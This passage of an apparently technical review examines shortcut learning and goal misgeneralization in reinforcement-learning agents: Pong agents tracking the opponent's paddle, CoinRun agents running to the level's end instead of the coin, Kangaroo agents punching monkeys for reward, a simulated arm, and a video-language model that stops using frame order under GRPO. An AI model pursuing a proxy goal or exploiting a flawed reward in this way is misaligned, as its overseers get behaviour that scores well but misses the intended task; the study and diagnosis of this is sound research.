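Both remedies depend on a person recognising that the opponent's paddle is a poor guide. The tree makes this easier to notice, but it describes the SCoBot, not the agents that learned from pixels. For those agents, the evidence is that they failed the same test. The method also needs a suitable list of objects. For Ms. Pac-Man, the list would have to describe the maze, which the current one doesn't. Modest detection errors seem less of a problem. With 5% of objects missing and random position errors of about 3 pixels, the network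 versions of the agents learned comparable policies in every game tested except Kangaroo.

### An opponent that stands still

The pixel agents had never seen a frame without the opponent, so hiding it might have disrupted their networks in some general way. A better test would keep the opponent on the screen but stop it from following the ball.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) includes a test of this kind. The researchers edited the console's memory so that the opponent stands still whenever the ball moves towards the agent. They tested agents trained only on the normal game, mostly for 200 million frames. In the table below, M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 are variants of DQN, and IMPALA is an actor-critic algorithm that learns from games played by many parallel copies of the agent.

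| Player | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO, given a list of object positions | 19 | −20 |
| PPO, given a simplified picture of the objects | 19 | 17 |
| SCoBots | 16 | 17 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

The agent that received a list of object positions is the most informative, because it can't have failed by misreading an image or not recognising the ball. It was given the ball's coordinates directly but had not learned to use them independently of the opponent.

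However, the shortcut isn't inevitable. The PPO agents that received a simplified picture, with the background removed and the objects drawn on separate planes, lost only two points. They had trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, so either the input or the shorter training could explain the small loss. The SCoBots did not decline at all. We would expect this if their inputs left out the opponent, as the inputs of the corrected 2024 agents did.

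IMPALA also held up, although it was much weaker than most of the others in the normal game. The paper suggests several features of its training as possible reasons. Its network may also matter, but the paper describes PPO's network inconsistently. The main text says that PPO used the standard network, while an appendix describes an IMPALA-style one. If the appendix is right, the type of network can't explain why PPO failed and IMPALA didn't.

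Together with the decision tree and the test with the opponent hidden, these scores are strong evidence that many Pong agents depend on the opponent's paddle. They don't show exactly how the agents use it. To test this, one could shift the opponent's paddle by 20 pixels in a single frame and measure how far the agent then moves its own. An agent that copies the opponent's height should move its paddle nearly 20 pixels, while one that uses the opponent's position only to aim its shots should still meet the ball.

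### Simpler games and the comparison with people

The 2025 study covers 17 games, with between one and four variations of each. Most variations are meant to make the game easier or to leave its difficulty unchanged. To combine the games, the researchers used a scale on which random play scores 0 and an expert human scores 1:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (expert human − random).

Averaged over the middle half of the results, scores for five of the six pixel-based algorithms fell by between 1.0 and 1.4 on this scale. IMPALA's score fell by 0.5 and stayed above the expert level on average. SCoBots' scores fell by only 0.2, but they started lower and so had less room to fall.

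To check whether the variations were simply harder, the researchers recruited people online and assigned each of them one of 15 games. (The paper gives the number of participants as 128, 134 and 160 in different places.) Participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the normal game and one variation for 15 minutes each. Their average scores were higher on the variation than on the normal game in 13 games, and lower in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based algorithms, lost more than half of its margin over random play in 10 of the 15 games when it played the variations.

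In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the cars stopped moving, people's average score rose from 18 to 36, while DQN's fell from 27 to 0 and PPO's from 31 to about 8.

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey. When the researchers removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, people's average score rose from 460 to 2,431, while PPO's fell from 13,525 to 0. Unlike the failure in Pong, this one comes from a flaw in the reward, which removing the monkeys exposed. Delfosse and colleagues had already found that punching monkeys earns more than rescuing the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight.

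The comparison with people is based on how much scores changed, not on the scores themselves. On the Pong variation, people's margin over random play rose by about 55%, from 5.4 points to 8.4, while PPO's fell by about 85%. But people still averaged −12.2, only slightly better than PPO's −15. They had also practised for at least 25 minutes before the variation and could keep learning while playing it, whereas the agents' networks were fixed. The human results are good evidence that most of the variations are manageable, but weaker evidence about how people and agents compare in adapting to something new.

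A fall in score also doesn't identify the feature an agent depended on, since some variations change several things at once. Disabling the enemies in Seaquest, for instance, also removes the points for shooting them. Even a single type of change, such as recolouring, can give different results depending on the details. When the 2025 researchers turned all the bricks in Breakout red, DQN scored 144, compared with 123 in the normal game. Beylier and colleagues had found that different brick colours reduced their DQN agents' scores almost to zero. Both results can be right, since the agents and the colours differed, but a DQN agent that passes one recolouring test could still fail another. The 2025 DQN agents scored 4 points with a red paddle and ball and unchanged bricks.

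## CoinRun: agents that run to the end of the level instead of to the coin

The Pong agents mostly stopped playing well when the opponent's paddle no longer followed the ball. An agent in CoinRun, however, can keep its skill after a change to the game but use it to go to the wrong place and miss the reward.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the platform game CoinRun to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. In each level, the character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond obstacles. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle, collects the coin, or uses up 1,000 time steps. Only the coin gives a reward. Since the coin always lies at the end, an agent earns the same return whether it heads for the coin or for the end of the level.

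### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In every level, the coin was beside the wall at the right-hand end. They then placed the coin in random spots the agents could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin.

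In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. This is weak evidence that it aimed for the coin, because a policy that chose at random between running right and jumping right got the coin in 55.50% of levels, as the coin often lies on the way. The difference of 3.6 percentage points is too large to come from the choice of levels, but the trained agent also avoids obstacles better and so passes more coins, which could explain the difference. In one level, the agent reached the end wall and kept jumping against it while the coin was in view behind the agent.

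Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Their agents missed the coin less often than this policy did, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

### A little variety in training

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often during testing. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

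It is surprising that 2% is enough. By Armstrong and colleagues' figures, an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 41% of the levels where the coin has been moved. If the coin is moved in 2% of levels, such an agent misses the reward in only 0.8% of all levels.

The time limit may help explain why such a small loss has an effect. An agent that runs past the coin stays in the level until its 1,000 steps run out. If a successful run takes 100 steps and every run that misses the coin takes 1,000, then 0.8% of the levels account for about 8% of the training data, and much of that data shows an end wall that brings no reward.

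Slightly varying the goal's position during training doesn't always prevent this shortcut. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

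### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Like Shah and colleagues, Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization only for agents that stay capable under new conditions but earn little reward because they appear to pursue a different reward. A capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to reach bad outcomes that an incompetent agent would reach only by accident.

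To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of a recorded path τ. In one, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward R. In the other, it comes from a "device", a fixed rule d that turns observations into actions without any goal. Averaging over the possible rewards and rules gives

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

where η is the prior probability of each reward or rule. The policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward at test is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average.

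They checked this on paths in a 20 by 20 grid. For paths that went straight to the goal's old location, the natural logarithm of the probability was −14.1 if the agent had a goal and −30 under the other explanation, so the paths were about 8 million times more likely if the agent had a goal. Other paths were random until they met a memorised route, and the probability that these came from a goal-directed agent was 6.7%.

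The researchers wrote these paths by rule rather than taking them from trained agents. The calculation also becomes infeasible in complex environments, so for CoinRun we have to judge from the agent's behaviour.

Agents can learn a wrong goal even if it only partly matches the right one in training. In another of their games, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key made sense. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

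### The policy and the value estimate disagree

Langosco and colleagues tested what the CoinRun agent's critic, the part of PPO that estimates future reward, had learned. They compared its output on 950 images with and without a coin. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

They also made gradient maps of the critic's output. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, and sometimes highlighted enemies and saws too. The researchers concluded from the maps only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, since the coin could still have mattered somewhat. Comparing images with and without the coin was much more conclusive.

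We can't infer what the policy does from either result. To test whether it had the same goal as the critic, the researchers made the end wall permeable. A policy with that goal would stop at the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, even though the critic gave its highest value just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall, so even a perfect map of the critic would have suggested the wrong goal for the policy.

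### Tracing a CoinRun agent's mistakes

In 2020, another group of researchers studied a CoinRun agent with attribution, which divides a network's output among the things that contributed to it. They had trained the agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps, and it failed only about one level in 200. Instead of going back to the pixels, they divided the critic's value V among the activations of the third of five convolutional layers, using a method called integrated gradients:

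attribution of aᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂V/∂aᵢ at activations t × a) dt.

Here a is the list of activations, and t increases from 0 to 1. The method averages the gradient as the whole layer goes from zero to its actual activations, because the gradient can change along the way. The attributions add up to V for the actual activations minus V with the layer at zero.

The layer has 32 channels at many positions, which gives too many values to read individually. The researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, which describes a large table of numbers as a sum of a few patterns, to find groups of channels whose attributions tended to occur together. They named each pattern by looking at the frames where it was strongest. Several patterns corresponded to kinds of object, such as coins, saws and enemies moving left.

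This let them follow individual failures step by step. In one, an enemy passed in front of a saw and hid it while the agent was in the air. The agent had no memory of earlier frames, so it drifted too far to the right and hit the saw. They also traced false detections. The estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step when the coin pattern responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that appeared next to a wall. Another time, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a saw.

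To check the patterns, the researchers edited the network. If v is the direction in the 32 channels that corresponds to saws, multiplying the activations by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it. They built this into the weights of the next layer and tested each version on 10,000 levels:

| Version | Failures at saws | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
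| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Saw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

These edits are good evidence that the network used the patterns to avoid the objects. But the network also detected saws by other means. When the researchers made the saws invisible to the original network, failures at saws rose to 32.20%. Removing the saw pattern produced an increase only about 39% as large.

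### More levels, clearer features

The researchers also trained agents on different numbers of levels. Two of the researchers independently judged what share of eight patterns in each network made sense, without being told how many levels it was trained on. Each row of the table averages the results for two networks, and the shares are also averaged across the two judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Patterns judged interpretable |
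| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so the training score did not reveal these differences. In the network trained on 100 levels, the patterns focused on irrelevant background objects, and the value rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left.

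The judgements were subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5% of the patterns interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on from how smooth its value curves were. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about attribution on agents trained with little variety. Pandev, for example, compared saliency maps of CoinRun agents trained on only 10 levels.

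### Could attribution have revealed the wrong goal?

In the 2020 study, coins usually had positive attribution, but this doesn't show that the agent was aiming for them. Every coin lay at the end of a level, and the attribution was computed for the critic, so it doesn't describe the policy.

The researchers themselves noticed part of the problem. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall beside it, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both total 2, so training doesn't determine which split the network learns, and an accurate map would show whichever one it happened to learn.

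A map of the policy can also be ambiguous. Each of two invented agents moves right when its logit z is positive and left when z is negative. Let v be 1 if a coin is visible and 0 otherwise, and let s be +1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left.

- Agent A has z = 1 + 2v.
- Agent B has z = 1 + 2sv.

In training, a visible coin is always to the right, so both agents have a logit of 3 when they see it and 1 when they don't. Hiding the coin lowers the logit by 2 in both, and a map made by hiding parts of the picture would be identical for the two agents. But when the coin is to the left, agent A still has a logit of 3 and runs away from it, while agent B has a logit of −1 and turns back, so only agent B is going for the coin. Measuring reliance on training frames more precisely would not separate the agents, because none of those frames shows a coin to the left.

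The goal "move right" is also hard to detect with any measure of input reliance, because an agent can move right out of habit, without responding to any cue. The agent could rely on saws, enemies and platforms for good reasons, and a map of the inputs it relies on would not show where it was trying to go.

Attribution could still have raised suspicion, because the end wall was as prominent as the coin. But someone would then have had to move the coin to find out whether it mattered.

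### Scoreboards and clouds

An agent can also rely on parts of the picture that have no effect on the game. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, call this observational overfitting. Their first example is Sonic the Hedgehog, where agents trained on 47 levels and earned reward for moving forward. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, as well as clouds and background textures. All of these change as the character advances, so they correlate with progress.

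The researchers then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it reached the training target of 5,000 points. The scoreboard alone was therefore enough to succeed in training, but this doesn't show that agents that saw the whole screen relied on it. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average score on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. This suggests that the visible scoreboard lowered scores on new levels somewhat, but agents trained without it still scored far below 5,000 on those levels, so most of the gap must have other causes.

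To study the problem in a controlled way, Song and colleagues write the observation as

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s)),

where s is the true state of the game, f encodes it in the same way in every level, g_θ encodes it differently in each level θ, and h combines the two. In a linear control task with only one training level, a policy can take a fraction α of its information from f and the remaining 1 − α from g_θ. Every value of α gives the same return in that level, but only α = 1 works in all levels. In a one-step version of the task, they prove that gradient descent doesn't remove the part that depends on g_θ.

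They also trained 16 types of network on 100 CoinRun levels. All scored 9 or 10 out of 10 in training, but between 2.5 and 6.5 on new levels. The coin was still at the end of those levels, so this drop is a loss of capability. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on a thousand times as many levels, which gave the agents the skill to reach the end of new levels but no reason to prefer the coin.

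### ReCCoVER: breaking correlations one at a time

Moving the coin works as a test because someone suspected the coin's position. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, tried to make this kind of test more systematic for agents that receive a short list of named features. Their method has six steps:

1. Find critical states, where the agent's estimate of future reward is at least as high as in any state it could reach with its next action. These are often moments just before a large reward.
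2. Train a second network that can play with different sets of features. In each episode, the algorithm picks a set at random, blanks out the other features and tells the network which ones remain.
3. From each critical state, create altered environments by forcing one feature to a new value. This breaks its link with the features that normally determine it.
4. Keep only the altered states that are new to the agent. A state seen n times has a novelty of 1/√n, or 1 if the agent never saw it, and the novelty must exceed 0.9. In practice this keeps states that the agent has seen once or never.
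5. Run the original policy and the policies with fewer features for a few steps in each altered environment, and compare their returns.
6. If a policy without some feature does much better than the original, flag the state. A person then works out in which part of the game the feature is harmful.

In many intervention tests, including hiding the opponent in Pong, a policy may fail simply because the altered game is too hard. The comparison in step 5 addresses this objection, because if another policy succeeds in the altered game by ignoring a feature, the game is still playable.

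The researchers tested ReCCoVER on two agents with planted shortcuts. In the first test, a taxi had to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. They added a description of the passenger that correlated with the destination, and randomised the destination feature in training so that the agent had to rely on the description. ReCCoVER examined 16 critical states and flagged four, one for each possible destination, all at drop-off. It did not flag the pick-up states, because the agent didn't yet need to know the destination.

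In the second game, a car learned to copy the car in front and ignore the traffic light. The method flagged the state in which the car in front drove through a red light. The best set of features depends on the situation, because the agent needs to track the car in front to avoid hitting it but should ignore it at a red light. When the researchers retrained both agents to use the suggested features in the affected states, the method found no more problems.

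Both tests had a known answer and only five or six features. Gajcin and Dusparic also limited the search to four sets of features in one game and three in the other. They describe the work as exploratory, with several steps still done by hand.

The method might miss the failure in CoinRun, even if the coin's position is a named feature. In the taxi game, a policy that can't see the description has to learn to use the destination. In CoinRun, every policy can succeed in training by moving right, whichever features it sees, so none needs to learn to turn back for a coin. All of them could fail when the coin moves, and the method would then treat the altered level as too hard.

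### Finding the levels that matter

Researchers have recently tried to automatically find levels that reveal whether an agent has learned the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal can do badly on the true goal in that level. Suppose such levels make up a share α of training, and training stops when the agent's return is within ε of the best possible (on a scale from 0 to 1). They prove that an agent with the wrong goal can meet this threshold whenever α ≤ ε.

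An alternative is to choose levels by regret, which is the best achievable return in a level minus the agent's own return. If an agent ignores the cheese in a maze, its regret is high when the cheese is not in its usual corner, so an adversary that selects for high regret will keep producing such mazes. In theory, an agent trained to within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in any mix of levels. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on a fixed mix, but some agents still learned the wrong goal.

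This approach doesn't require anyone to guess the wrong goal beforehand, but it requires a simulator that can produce levels that reveal that goal, and a reward that is correct in those levels. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without that reward. Their agent observed 50 unrewarded levels with moved coins and produced two candidate goals, and a person chose between them. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check.

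Decision trees offer another way to check whether an agent has learned the wrong goal, because a person can read their rules directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) applies them to a small grid world. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same place, but the test levels move both.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether an agent's goal can be predicted from its training history. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some of them on two different objects in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. A single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of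 the pairs left out of the fitting. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though they had never had to choose between objects in training.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar test, where an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The result probably depends on the particular colours and shapes, since Brown and Young's agents responded most strongly to crosses and least to black.

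The agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If this holds in other games, retraining an agent on a corrected task may not remove its old goal, so researchers would need to repeat the test with the old cue after retraining.

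## A simulated arm that presses buttons without looking at them

In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent could succeed without going for it. Similarly, in a task where a simulated arm presses coloured buttons, the buttons stay in the same places, so the agent can learn where to reach without looking for them. Beylier and colleagues used attention profiles to check whether agents in this task relied too heavily on one of their senses.

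### The arm and its senses

Ikkala, Fischer and colleagues created the task in *Breathing Life Into Biomechanical User Models* (2022), as part of a framework for simulating people who use physical devices. Designers could test a prototype on these simulated users before paying for a study with human participants. The researchers started from an anatomical model of the arm with 50 muscles and switched off two wrist movements and 24 muscles, most of which move the fingers. This left 26 muscles and five joints, three of them at the shoulder. The index finger is permanently extended.

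A neural network trained with PPO controls the muscles. Its outputs, one per muscle, raise or lower each muscle's activation relative to the current level. The network has two main sources of information:

- **Vision** is a picture of 120 by 80 pixels from a camera placed roughly where the head would be. The camera can't turn, so the agent never literally looks towards or away from the buttons. What can vary is how much the network uses the part of the picture that shows them.
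- **Body position**, or proprioception, consists of the angle, velocity and acceleration of each joint, the activation of each muscle, and the coordinates of the fingertip. That makes 44 numbers.

The network also receives the force on the fingertip.

Let b(c) be the position of the button with colour c, and f the position of the fingertip. The fingertip must move by b(c) − f to reach the correct button. The body-position inputs give f exactly. If the buttons never move, b(c) has only four possible values, which the network can store in its weights. It then needs the picture only to determine which colour to press, not to locate the buttons. If the buttons shift by a random amount δ, the fingertip must move by b(c) + δ − f, and only the picture gives δ before the finger touches anything.

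### What the agents attended to

In each trial, a display shows one of four colours and the agent has to press the button of that colour with enough force. The trial ends when the agent succeeds or after four seconds. Each episode has ten trials.

Beylier and colleagues found that agents trained with fixed buttons attended more to body position than to vision throughout training, although their attention to vision grew as they pressed more of the right buttons. The researchers suggest that the agents used something like muscle memory, attending to the display but not to the buttons.

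The larger share for body position is weak evidence of this, because any controller needs to know where the arm is, however it finds the target. The researchers therefore trained ten agents with fixed buttons and ten with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm, and compared how much each group attended to the buttons after 50 million steps. The agents trained with moving buttons attended to them more, by 1.31 standard deviations (Cohen's d = −1.31, where the sign only reflects the order of subtraction; p = 0.009).

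The paper calls this a paired t-test, which would compare each agent with a partner in the other group. But the reported numbers fit a test on two separate groups. With ten agents in each, such a test gives

t = 1.31 × √(10/2) = 2.93,

which for 18 degrees of freedom corresponds to p = 0.009. If the 1.31 came from paired differences, t would be 1.31 × √10 = 4.14, and p would be about 0.0025. So "paired" is probably a slip in the description, and the result stands. The paper is also inconsistent about the training curves for the two arm tasks, which it attributes to three agents in the text and to ten in a figure caption.

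The researchers repeated the comparison using gradient maps and again found more attention to moving buttons on average, but they call that test inconclusive (p > 0.01). The main result only just passes the same threshold, so the two methods may disagree very little.

### A large gap in skill

The agents with fixed buttons scored 76.4 on average and those with moving buttons scored −4.5. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Model Breathe?*, describe a reward for this task that helps to interpret these scores. A correct press earns 8 points. At every other step the agent pays a distance cost of

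(1 − e^(−10d)) / 10,

where d is the distance in metres from the fingertip to the right button, plus a cost for muscular effort. Ten correct presses are worth 80 points, so if Beylier and colleagues used this reward, the agents with fixed buttons pressed nearly every button correctly and lost only a few points to costs.

A score of −4.5 is harder to interpret. The distance penalty can't exceed 0.1 per step, and a failed trial lasts 80 steps at the 20 steps per second that Ikkala and colleagues used in training, so it loses up to 8 points. Ignoring effort, an agent that kept its finger far from the button in every failed trial could score −4.5 with almost five correct presses out of ten. An agent that never pressed a button correctly could get the same score by keeping its finger within about 6 mm of the right one. The scores also varied widely between agents, with a standard deviation of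 12.0, compared with 0.25 for fixed buttons.

These agents were far from mastering the task, and they could have failed in several ways. In their study of reward design, Selder and colleagues saw some agents learn to press only the green button and others press only the buttons nearest the arm's starting position. Agents that got no reward for completing a press touched the buttons from the side. The total score doesn't show which of these failures occurred with moving buttons, but the share of correct presses for each button would.

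### Did the fixed-button agents overfit?

Beylier and colleagues conclude that the reliance on body position could be overfitting to redundant cues. As support, they cite the lower score with moving buttons, which they say reflects a harder task. But that score shows only that the task is harder to learn when the buttons move. If the agents trained with fixed buttons did overfit, they would fail when those buttons moved, and the published experiment doesn't test this.

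The attention result has a similar limit. It shows that agents rely more on seeing the buttons when training makes this informative, as we would expect, but the fixed-button agents may still rely on it enough to correct their aim.

The gap in skill also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because poorly trained agents may attend more to the buttons whatever the task. However, in the fixed-button task, attention to vision increased as the agents improved, so if skill were the only difference, we would expect the weaker group to attend to vision less. A direct check would compare the moving-button agents with early checkpoints of the fixed-button agents that had similar scores.

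Part of the difference in attention could also come from differences between the pictures, if the researchers computed the two groups' profiles on separate sets of pictures.

It would also help to train the moving-button agents until they could do the task, for example by starting with small shifts and gradually increasing them. The arm can reach by sight. Ikkala and colleagues trained it to point at spheres that appeared at random positions in a 60 by 60 cm area, and it hit 1,395 of 1,400, taking 0.69 seconds on average. The buttons are harder because the agent has to match colours and press with enough force, whereas the spheres had a radius of 5 to 15 cm and the finger could pass into them.

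### Moving the buttons after training

The decisive test would change the buttons for agents that had already learned with fixed ones, give them no further training, and record where the finger goes. Three versions would be informative:

| Change | If the agent remembers positions | If the agent uses the sight of the buttons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift the buttons by 10 cm | The finger goes to the old position | The finger goes to the new position |
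| Swap the colours of two buttons | It presses the old position, which now has the wrong colour | It presses the right colour in its new position |
| Shift the buttons in the camera picture only | It presses the right button | It misses by the size of the shift |

Where the finger lands is more informative than the score. A low score could mean that the unfamiliar picture disrupted the network in some general way, which was also a possible objection to hiding the opponent in Pong. General disruption is a much weaker explanation when the finger goes accurately to the button's old position.

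For the first test, we can write

landing point = old position + k × shift.

The value of k is 0 for an agent that works entirely from memory and 1 for an agent that works entirely from sight. If the buttons shift by 10 cm and the finger lands 2 cm from the old position in the same direction, k is 0.2. Researchers could calculate k at every checkpoint and plot it beside the attention profile to see whether the two change together.

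In the first test, an agent might see that a button had moved but not know how to reach its new position. The colour swap avoids this problem because both buttons are in places the agent has already learned to reach. The third version keeps the physical task the same, so an agent that ignores the sight of the buttons should do as well as before.

Even if k turned out to be zero, this would be a fault only for some purposes. A person who has used the same control panel for years may also press its buttons without looking, so the agent could be a reasonable model of a practised user. Designers who train a new agent for every layout might never notice the problem. It would matter if they used one trained agent to compare several layouts, since every new layout would look unusable.

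### Parking a car with a joystick

Beylier and colleagues also followed agents that used the same arm to park a remote-controlled car. The agent has ten seconds to reach a joystick on a gamepad and use it to accelerate and brake until the car is inside a marked area.

At first, most of the reward came from moving the arm towards the joystick, and attention to body position increased. Later, the reward came from parking the car, and attention shifted until the agents attended more to vision than to body position, the opposite of the button task.

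We would expect this shift from an agent that is learning the intended task. Body position is enough to guide the hand to a gamepad that never moves, but it doesn't show how far the car is from the parking area. Once reward depends on that distance, the network has to get it from the picture. To tell whether a change in a reliance curve is a warning, we therefore have to check whether the task requires the input that gains influence at that stage.

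A shortcut can also remain in one part of the task without showing in the curve. The agents may have memorized the gamepad's position, just as the others may have memorized the buttons' positions. The later rise in attention to vision would not reveal this, because it could come entirely from watching the car. Testing for it would require moving the gamepad.

During training in both tasks, attention shifted from the joints' accelerations toward their velocities. The researchers link this to the need to control the arm's speed. This change also looks like ordinary learning, but they report no experiment that altered the velocity inputs.

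### Testing trained arms on new shades of grey

Some of the same researchers have since tested how changes in brightness affect trained arms. In *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026) trained 247 agents to point at a target or follow a moving one. The agents saw greyscale pictures, with shades from 0 for black to 1 for white. Each agent trained with a different combination of shades for the objects, the background and, in some cases, a distracting object. The researchers then tested the agents, without retraining them, on shades the agents had not seen.

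With no distractor, pointing agents succeeded in 70% to 100% of trials. The best agent, which trained with black objects on a black background, was also the least robust, because even small changes in brightness made its pointing collapse. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, and most combinations had a single training run, so small differences between agents could be due to chance, but the collapse is too large for chance to explain.

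Many agents depended more on the order of the shades than on their exact values. If the target had been darker than the background in training, the agent coped better with new shades that kept the target darker. In the pointing task, movement also helped, and the target's shade made little difference to performance when a distractor of the same shape moved. When the distractor stood still, only brightness distinguished it from the target, and agents did worse as the contrast between the two decreased.

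Selder and colleagues suggest that agents trained on black backgrounds may have learned to treat any pixel above zero as part of an object. This rule would be easy to learn but would fail on a grey background. It doesn't fully explain the black-on-black agent, because a perfectly black target would have no pixels above zero. Shading or highlights may have made the target faintly visible.

Alternatively, this agent may not have needed to see the target. In Ikkala and colleagues' version of the pointing task, the agent also receives how long its fingertip has been inside the target. An agent with that input could sweep its finger until the number began to rise, then hold still. But blind search would work less well for following a moving target, and black on black gave the best results on that task too. It therefore seems more likely that the target was faintly visible. Deleting the target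 from the camera image but leaving it in the simulation would show whether the agent pointed by sight.

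## A video-language model that stops using the order of the frames

Like the simulated arm, a model that answers questions about videos has two main sources of information: the frames and the wording of the question. If the wording reveals the answer, or one frame is enough, the model can earn its reward without using the rest of the video.

A video-language model combines a large language model with a vision encoder, a network that turns frames into units the language model can process alongside words. Developers first train it on large amounts of text and images. Many then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program sets the reward by checking each answer against a known correct one.

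A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose three of five answers are correct and earn 1, while the other two earn 0.1. The average reward is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.44, so the advantages are +0.82 and −1.22. If all five earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The calculation takes no account of how the model arrived at an answer.

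### The frame-shuffling test

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, on video questions with GRPO. The vision encoder stayed frozen. The reward was

r = 0.9a + 0.1f,

where a is 1 for a correct answer, f is 1 if the answer appears inside the required tag, and both are otherwise 0.

To follow the model through training, Xu tested its checkpoints on 640 multiple-choice questions with five options each. The questions came from the public NExT-QA collection, did not appear in training, and asked about the order or progression of events. The model answered each question twice, once with the original video and once with the same frames in random order. Xu calls the share of answers that stayed the same the visual-hacking score. We call it the shuffle score because it measures only whether shuffling the frames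 changes the answers. A model that guessed at random on the shuffled video would score about 0.2.

Until roughly step 16, shuffling the frames changed the answers to about 140 to 160 of the 640 questions, for a shuffle score of about 0.75 to 0.78. The score rose sharply between steps 16 and 24 and levelled off at about 0.91, with about 58 answers changed. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve and levelled off at 0.90. Accuracy on the original videos was 0.82 at the plateau, which does not indicate a problem.

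Xu interprets the rise as the start of a shortcut, in which the model stops using the video and answers from language alone. The rise is well established, since it is about eight times the sampling error for 640 questions and occurred in both runs. Its timing is less certain because the two runs, though seeded differently, may have received the same questions at the same steps. Xu kept the input pipeline fixed across runs to rule out effects of data order.

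### What an unchanged answer can mean

A question can mention the order of events but be answerable without knowing that order. For example, a question might ask what a girl did after putting down a cup, when only one of the five options appears anywhere in the video. A model can then choose correctly from a single frame, so shuffling the frames should not change its answer.

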